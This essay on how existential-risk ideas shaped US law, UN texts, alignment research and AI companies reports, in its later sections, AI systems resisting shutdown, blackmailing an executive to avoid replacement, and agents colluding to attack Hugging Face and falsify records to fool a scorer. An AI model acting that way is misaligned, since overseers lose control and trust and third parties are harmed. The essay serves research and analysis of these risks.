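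JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*, welcomed the law as the first detailed analysis of these risks by any nation, and wrote that it ordered action on prevention, preparation and resilience. "Prevention" overstates what the law requires. Officials must analyse threats and plan relief, and may recommend further steps to Congress, but the law does not require them to make a pandemic or a nuclear war less likely. The Secretary's only new authority is to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's bill to have no effect on direct spending and did not estimate what it would cost agencies to carry out.

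### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security paid the research organisation RAND to do the analysis. RAND delivered it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. The assessment does cite the early literature. Willis and colleagues credit Bostrom with the discussion that led to more academic research on existential risk, give his 2002 definition and explain his grid of scope and intensity, including his example of the ozone layer. In one footnote they name Schell and Sagan as forerunners. In another they discuss Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, and quote his definition of existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

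The analysts then partly reversed the narrowing that Congress had chosen. They noted that even extinction is hard to define, since some researchers consider a species effectively extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, and others disagree about whether uploaded minds would still be humanity. They decided to consider well-being and the stability of institutions as well as the number of deaths. This may be the clearest sign of conceptual influence in the American case, because the analysts had read Bostrom and Ord and restored some of the half of Bostrom's idea that Congress had left out.

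A personal connection may also have mattered. The RAND team thank Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, for advice, and he had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute. But the department had asked for a study of global catastrophic and existential risk, and any competent team reviewing the literature would have come across Bostrom's work.

Willis and colleagues included a section on why they did not focus on probabilities, and unlike Ord, they did not give a single figure for the century's risk. They do give probabilities for some hazards. An asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly every 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about every 15,000 years. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the chance is about 3 in a million for the asteroid and 1 in 500 for the volcano. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over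 80 percent. For AI, they call the likelihood "deeply uncertain", as there is little evidence or rigorous modelling.

Congress had asked for the total risk, but the summary doesn't give one. The omission seems reasonable, because adding a well-measured asteroid risk to an estimate of nuclear war that nobody can narrow down would produce a total no more meaningful than the nuclear estimate. The team did conclude that human activity had been raising the overall risk and would probably raise it further in the next decade.

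Willis and colleagues also disagreed with some official rhetoric, such as the claim by Lloyd Austin, then the Secretary of Defense, that climate change was an existential threat. They judged that two degrees of warming was likely but would be catastrophic only for particular places and regions, and they put the chance of more than four degrees at less than 1 percent. They mostly recommended more assessment, research and talks between countries, with detailed plans to follow where the evidence is good enough.

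### What happened to the strategy

The strategy for civilians has fared worse than the assessment. Congress set no deadline for it. FEMA has to lead an exercise within a year of the strategy's completion, and the Secretary has to report on the exercise within a year after that, so neither deadline takes effect until the strategy is finished. There is no clear public sign that it has been. A strategy may still exist, since FEMA keeps some of its interagency plans off public systems and Congress dropped the requirement to publish.

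Meanwhile, President Trump called for the dissolution of FEMA in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). In May 2026, a council he had appointed instead proposed a leaner agency and much more responsibility for the states, CBS News reported in *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*. The council also complained that FEMA had accumulated too many missions. Planning for the collapse of civilisation is the sort of extra mission it had in mind, or at least one that would be easy to cut. The council's plan also relies on state governments, which the 2022 law requires planners to assume are barely working.

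The duty itself was still in the U.S. Code in September 2026. The next assessment is not due until 2033.

### Finland and the United Nations

In 2017, three years before the COVID-19 pandemic, Finland's government funded *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a report by the Global Priorities Project, a policy group with close ties to Bostrom's institute. The University of Cambridge, citing a professor of international relations at Tampere University, says that its own centre inspired Finland to commission the report. The commission placed no new duties on Finland.

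The idea of existential risk reached the United Nations mainly through people who already accepted it. Bostrom appeared there in October 2015. Ord wrote an essay on existential risks for the 2020 *Human Development Report* and advised the office of Secretary-General António Guterres. In 2021 the office published *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's programme for reforming the UN.

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) went furthest in defining the term. Willis and colleagues quote its definition, which covers events "leading to either human extinction or the irreversible end of development". This keeps both parts of Bostrom's idea but replaces "potential" with "development", a word UN agencies have used for decades and one that does not suggest posthumans.

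The RAND team present this definition as an example of how public institutions understand existential risk. But its lead author, Maxime Stauffer, co-founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that promotes concern for the long-term future in international policy. The institute also paid for the literature review and survey behind UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a briefing note produced with the International Science Council. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a background review for that note, name the Simon Institute and the Cambridge centre as collaborators. They call the note *Hazards with Catastrophic or Existential Potential*, which may have been a working title. These ties make the field's wording in a UN document weak evidence that diplomats reached the same view on their own, and better evidence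 that the field's members had learned how to write for the UN.

Member states themselves referred to existential risk in September 2024, when they adopted the Pact for the Future in the General Assembly and described themselves as "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks". Neither the Pact nor its annexed Declaration on Future Generations is legally binding. The Pact also doesn't define "existential", so a delegate from a low-lying island could reasonably take it to mean the threat that rising seas pose to her country.

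### The pandemic as a rival explanation

Most of the official activity came after COVID-19 had killed millions of people and shown how badly prepared governments were. Perhaps the pandemic would have led to all of it even if philosophers had not written about existential risk.

This has some merit. The British chapter, the parliamentary group and the Finnish report all predate the pandemic, but none of them obliged a government to act. The American law came in 2022, after the pandemic began. Jens Orback, director of the Global Challenges Foundation, also argued from COVID-19 in his foreword to the Senate committee's own source, the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021). He wrote that the pandemic "highlights the need to better understand global risks".

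But the pandemic doesn't explain well why the law covers supervolcanoes. Governments frightened by a virus could be expected to buy vaccines and reorganise their health agencies. They had less reason to ask for a joint assessment of asteroids, nuclear war and AI, or to write a legal definition of extinction risk. Scholars had been grouping these threats together since Leslie and Bostrom. The Senate committee doesn't mention COVID-19 in its reasons for the bill, and lists pandemics as one hazard among several. It may have left COVID-19 out for tactical reasons, since by 2022 the pandemic had become a bitter party issue and the bill needed votes from both sides.

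Concern about war is another possible cause of the relief strategy. Congress told the planners to prepare civilians for "periods of heightened tension" and to assume that American forces were already in an armed or cyber conflict. These instructions resemble Cold War civil defence, and the senators introduced the bill four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The strategy could have come from that tradition without any contribution from Bostrom or the pandemic.

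The early work probably had the most effect on the assessment, supplying the list of threats and the idea of studying them together. COVID-19 made politicians more willing to listen, and without it the American bill might have waited years for a vote. Without the early work, there would probably still have been inquiries into pandemics and new resilience offices, but Congress would have been much less likely to request an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

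## Theories of superintelligence and research on AI alignment

RAND's analysts had little evidence for judging the risk from AI. For decades the case for worrying had consisted almost entirely of arguments about machines that did not exist. Two of those arguments shaped research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The first is that a machine can be intelligent without having good goals. The second is that intelligent machines with very different goals can have reasons to do the same dangerous things. By 2026 researchers could test parts of both arguments on real systems.

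### Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro

Theories of superintelligence started with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also argued, at the start of the paper, that human survival depends on building the machine early. Later writers adopted the idea of an intelligence explosion, but made the control of such machines, which Good had mentioned only in passing, their main problem.

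Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2000s that people misjudge the problem of AI alignment because they imagine machines with human motives. He gave the example of old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed she was attractive in herself, rather than just to humans. In the same way, people may expect any intelligent machine to value kindness or knowledge because they value those things themselves.

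In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote that he expected advanced AI systems to show "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Four years later Bostrom combined this idea with the earlier line of thought in a paper.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for good plans needs a standard for ranking them, but it works equally well with any standard. The same skill could be used to find a cure for a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

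He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom gives several reasons why a sufficiently intelligent machine might not discover what is right and then want to do it. He first cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. A strong enough desire could outweigh a moral belief, or the machine might never form the belief at all. He also uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

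The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't give the probability that a machine will have bad goals, or imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose. Bostrom separately claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Modern language models complicate that claim because they learn from human writing and can discuss human values fluently, though nobody has shown what final goals they have, if any.

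Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, found another gap. As far as its author could tell, the book never defines "final goal", and its defence of orthogonality relies on the possibility of a machine with stable, overwhelming final goals. People don't have such goals, and a machine might instead have many weak, shifting ones.

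Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a more damaging objection in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022). They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. If intelligence means skill at reaching given goals, orthogonality is plausible, but it is less clear why such a machine would escape human control. If it means human-like general intelligence, the machine could outwit people, but it could also reflect on its goals and reject them.

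This objection works against anyone who infers superhuman power directly from the word "superintelligence". Defenders can answer that being able to examine a goal is different from having a reason to drop it. A machine might understand every argument against counting sand, and judge those arguments by how much sand it would get to count. It could also be dangerous with planning and technical skill alone. Whether a system can have those skills without coming to question its goals is partly an empirical question, which the definitions can't settle.

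### Instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis alone would make an unfamiliar machine almost unpredictable. Bostrom adds the instrumental convergence thesis, under which some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He names five such aims and gives exceptions to each.

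| Aim | Why it helps | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | A program with many copies may not need any particular one to survive |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones | Taking on a new goal, such as honouring promises, may win others' trust |
| Greater intelligence | It leads to better decisions | Good advice from others may be cheaper |
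| Better technology | It gets more out of the same inputs | Development may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already own everything within reach |

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He wrote that people with all sorts of goals fill in tax returns to avoid getting into trouble, not because they have a drive to do so.

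On this view, a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could threaten everyone. It would have reason to acquire more matter for its computers and to remove anyone who might switch it off. It might cooperate with people, but only while doing so produced the most digits. Even a modest goal might not make a machine safe. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still count them again to raise its confidence that there are 32, and it would go on acquiring resources for more checks if these had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

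A small calculation shows why the thesis is attractive. Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine others open. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the outcome it prefers most, there is a 9 in 10 chance that it would rather stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems along these lines. But the result depends on treating the machine's goals as random, and designers who train a machine to accept shutdown are trying to make it much more likely to prefer that outcome over the others.

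J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents whose desires were chosen at random in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) and found less convergence than Bostrom had. The agents tended to avoid leaving things to chance, to keep their present desires, and to prefer choices that left them more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

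David Thorstad adds that an agent may want some extra resources without wanting so many that it would have to disempower humanity to get them. Most people, for example, would like more money, but few try to take over a country. The theorems provide little information about how far an agent would go to gain resources.

Bostrom would reply that a powerful enough machine could expand using very few resources, so even a slight benefit would justify expanding. This reply applies to the machine he mostly had in mind, one with no serious rivals. He conceded that the reasons to expand become complicated in a world of competing agents, in ways that nobody fully understood. Defenders can also point out that companies don't choose goals at random. They select systems that finish long and difficult tasks, which may favour systems that treat restrictions as obstacles. That seems the better reply to Gallow,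 but it depends on how training works, which no theorem about random goals can establish.

### From the book to experiments

According to Sandberg, in 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). It surveys the ways a superintelligence might arise, including AI programs and the computer emulation of a human brain, and considers whether the first superintelligence could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

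Much of the rest is about control. Designers could restrict what the machine can do, but a confined machine might persuade someone to let it out. They could also try to give it safe motives, but a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. Testing may not reveal the danger, because a weak machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

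AI researchers encountered the ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before the book was published. His institute held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk, and an early manuscript of the book circulated among the participants. Sandberg also recalls that Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in 2013. Many AI developers still doubted that there was any science in the subject, so the institute's staff began publishing at AI conferences.

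At the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought academic and industrial AI researchers together with people from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles. Russell and colleagues wrote a list of research priorities to accompany an open letter that thousands of people signed. That summer the institute awarded about seven million dollars to 37 research teams. Roughly a quarter went to Bostrom's institute, and some went to computer scientists at other universities, who could now work on AI safety without being followers of Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached a wider audience, including some future founders of AI companies and, later, legislators.

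In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute treated one part of the theory mathematically. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Suppose a person presses a button to stop a robot whenever it goes outdoors. Because the robot then collects less reward outdoors, it may learn to stay inside or to keep the person away from the button. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules that would lead the robot to the behaviour it would have learned without the interruptions.

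"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that under suitable conditions, the common method Q-learning already allows a person to interrupt a robot without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available next, even if a person has forced the robot to do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a small change fixes this. The paper addresses Bostrom's worry that a goal-seeking system might resist being stopped, but it does not consider a machine that understands what a stop button is for and plans around it.

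A philosopher's concern became the subject of research co-authored by a DeepMind scientist, which is good evidence of influence. The University of Oxford quotes the scientist describing the collaboration as "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research", but the quotation comes from a press release, which is likely to be enthusiastic.

In the same month, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, mostly at Google and OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess to earn the reward for a clean room. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might fail in a factory after training in an office. People might also be unable to check its work often enough.

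In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the debate about misdirected superintelligence, but thought it unnecessary for their purpose and likely to make the discussion speculative. They used the example of a cleaning robot, which researchers could already test or simulate. This choice made the subject acceptable to engineers who would have ignored a paper on human extinction. It also makes Bostrom's influence on the paper hard to measure, since anyone who trains systems with rewards will eventually see one collect its reward in an unwanted way. The early theory probably contributed less to finding these failures than to the belief that they were related and would become more serious as systems improved.

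In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) remarked that no technical research agenda they knew of explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, although they knew several agendas well, including "Concrete Problems" and one with "Superintelligence" in its title. They thought this was partly because researchers found it easier to explain their work through smaller, more concrete safety problems. They also blamed the subject's origins in science fiction, the number of people with a stake in it, and computer science's habit of describing only the benefits of new technology.

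Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on present AI systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. They examined how 29 research directions could affect human survival and discussed possible harmful side effects of each. Superintelligence was central to Bostrom's account, but they argued that AI could threaten human survival without even reaching human level. They also focused mostly on extinction rather than lost potential, because extinction was more concrete and easier to agree on as an outcome to avoid.

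### Shutdown and blackmail experiments

Language models that can use tools made more direct tests possible. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

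The model's interference with its shutdown looks like self-preservation as a means to an end, since a computer that is off can't solve the remaining problems. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the model might be confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the interference stopped. If the model had a strong desire to survive, a clearer instruction shouldn't have been enough to stop it. Their test doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a system told to complete a task may treat shutdown as an obstacle.

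In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

The scenario left the models few other options, and planting a secret in an inbox encouraged them to use it. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about 55 percent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with under 7 percent when it wrote that it was a test. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting, but also shows how much the rates depend on the setting.

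### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had set up the test to tempt them into it. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then studied the agents' messages and written reasoning with help from Redwood, another research group.

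METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, an estimated 30 to 40 percent of which could not be completed in the permitted way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

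Many agents already knew how to get the required answers by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check they feared. The investigators had other AI agents label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

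| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking for opportunities | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row fits instrumental convergence well, because agents with different exercises sought the same general means, often without a clear idea of how these would help. Seeking information about the scorer fits too, since Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information. But the agents' final goals did not vary widely, since their exercises were similar, and about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one experimental model. The incident shows that one kind of goal can lead agents to seek access and information,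 which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's.

The agents' behaviour also counts against a simple version of self-preservation. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises, or even end their runs, so that the others could learn. One wrote "Sacrifice rational" in its reasoning. Bostrom had allowed for this, since he thought the continuation of a goal could matter more to software with many copies than the survival of any one copy. There are also simpler explanations. Many of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score, others pressured them, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

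The transcripts also bear somewhat on orthogonality. In the samples METR checked, agents often wrote that they were not doing the task as intended, and some expressed ethical doubts, but this very rarely stopped them. These systems can evidently recognise that something is wrong without being moved to stop, as Bostrom's reply to the moral objection requires. However, a model can write about ethics without having the kind of moral understanding that Müller and Cannon have in mind.

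The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents and did not inspect the labels in detail. They worried that these AI assistants had been too charitable to the agents in the transcripts. More research of this kind could correct such errors, but testing the convergence thesis itself would require systems whose goals actually differ.

### Services and normal technology

Eric Drexler, one of Bostrom's colleagues, doubted that advanced AI had to consist of agents with goals of their own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described an economy of specialised AI services, in which one system might design a product, another test it and a third improve the software. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, without any one of them having a plan for the world. Sandberg thinks this approach is closer to how engineers and companies like to work, and that it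 anticipated many later developments in language models.

The usual reply to Drexler is that customers will pay for agents, because an agent that can finish a long job alone saves more labour than a service that needs instructions at each step. Companies have built such agents. The Hugging Face agents raise a further difficulty for Drexler. Each had a narrow exercise and a limited budget, much like one of his services, but once they could communicate, they formed joint projects that lasted for days. This is closer to the interactions among many AI systems that Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to study than to Bostrom's single machine without rivals. Drexler's design could still work, but only if the services stay separate even when they could gain from combining.

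Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of the original picture in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades as organisations learned to use it. They think people should worry less about how intelligent a system is than about how much power people give it. They argue that nobody would put a system in charge of something important until it had proved reliable at smaller jobs, and that a machine that would turn everything into paperclips would have failed at those jobs first. To manage the remaining risks, they rely on familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions.

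Bostrom's treacherous turn is the obvious objection, since a good record at small jobs proves little if the system knows people are watching. The 2026 incident offers some support to both sides. OpenAI's failure to keep the agents apart was an ordinary security lapse, and Hugging Face ended its part of the trouble with an ordinary measure, cutting off the agents' access. But audits and monitoring need accurate records, and at least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with theirs. Investigators found falsified entries in 96 transcripts. These falsifications were small trials, and wherever agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

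## AI companies founded by people worried about superintelligence

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as an attempt to make advanced AI safer. Its first co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Shane Legg gave talks about the danger of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that they said would put safety first. All three companies now compete to build the most capable AI.

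Most AI researchers did not share the founders' worry. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, many prominent AI researchers thought his basic views implausible or a distraction, partly because AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

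### What DeepMind's founders had said

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is a mathematical study of an ideal learning agent and ends by discussing the wider implications of superintelligent machines. Legg also won a $10,000 prize from Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg spoke to about 50 people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s computers would be far more powerful and researchers would understand how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be building brain-like general AI, and the most promising would get time on the largest supercomputers. But there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI with reliably safe goals. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and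 Mustafa Suleyman.

Shane Legg told LessWrong in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but said nobody had a good estimate. He also thought that any abstract analysis of safety would be shaky until researchers had a concrete understanding of general AI, which, if true, gives people worried about the technology a reason to help build it.

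The evidence about Hassabis is weaker. In August 2010 he gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference associated with Yudkowsky's institute. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account of the company, describes the talk as an alibi, saying Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that he won Thiel over at a party by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded institutes in Cambridge and Boston, has written that his fund joined two later investment rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

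Legg brought the theory to DeepMind, and the community around the theory gave Hassabis access to an investor. Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, but he evidently thought this was his best chance, since he spent a year preparing for it.

### Altman, Musk and the fear of Google

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and suggested that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He gave a short version of the instrumental convergence argument, in which a machine wipes people out without malice, much as people wash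 bacteria off their hands. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject.

In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. Altman wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Beyond some checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person might have to approve each round of self-improvement. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

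Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran MIRI) and "especially" Dario Amodei. This acknowledgement is the best early evidence about a founder of Anthropic. It shows that Amodei knew the argument by 2015 and helped Altman with it, but not that he agreed. The following year, he and his co-authors deliberately left superintelligence aside in "Concrete Problems". He and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. By then they had watched language models improve from inside OpenAI, which may have worried them more than any book had.

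Altman proposed a company to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, less than three months after calling for regulation. The email appears in the *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on LessWrong drawn mostly from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first"; Google had bought DeepMind the year before. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would own the technology, and promised to support all regulation. In June he proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the project was under way.

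The emails between OpenAI's founders are good evidence of motive because the founders were not writing for the public. However, Musk and OpenAI each released the emails that helped their side. Safety comes up repeatedly. Altman wanted it to be "a first-class requirement", and he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

But rivalry comes up at least as often. Musk wanted to announce a billion dollars of funding for OpenAI rather than 100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his whole team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if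 DeepMind won. He said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI's founders wanted to make AI safer by spreading it widely. Greg Brockman, one of them, wrote that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Within a week of the launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised this idea with a parable about a cheap atomic bomb that explodes unless its builder gets everything right. To prevent any country from monopolising the bomb, the authorities send instructions to every household, and the world is soon in ruins. Someone emailed Musk a link to the post, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's lead scientist, replied that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment, but that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

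By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared that one of their own could gain sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. They needed far more money for computers and were discussing a for-profit company that Musk would control, at least at first. Brockman and Sutskever objected that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to court records quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", whether under Hassabis or anyone else. Musk told them he had had enough.

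### A model of the race

In October 2013, two years before OpenAI's launch, three researchers connected with Bostrom's institute analysed what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

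A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one version, every team knows how capable the others are. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Holding back is at least as good when

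*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the enmity is 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In the second case the rival could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it can expect the same value by doing nothing, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

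The team's most surprising result is about information. They compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which everyone knows everything. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
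|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

An AI race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one safety level for every possible race. Cutting corners would help it in a close race but would add risk for no benefit in the others. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, because it will probably lose otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader knows when a rival is close behind and cuts its safety to stay ahead.

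It is less clear whether teams that know their own strength should reveal it to each other. Sharing this information makes things worse in the second row of the table, where enmity is high, but helps in the third. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

"Racing to the Precipice" described AI research in 2013 as close to the safest case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. That has changed, because companies now publish test scores with each new model and outsiders rank the models within days.

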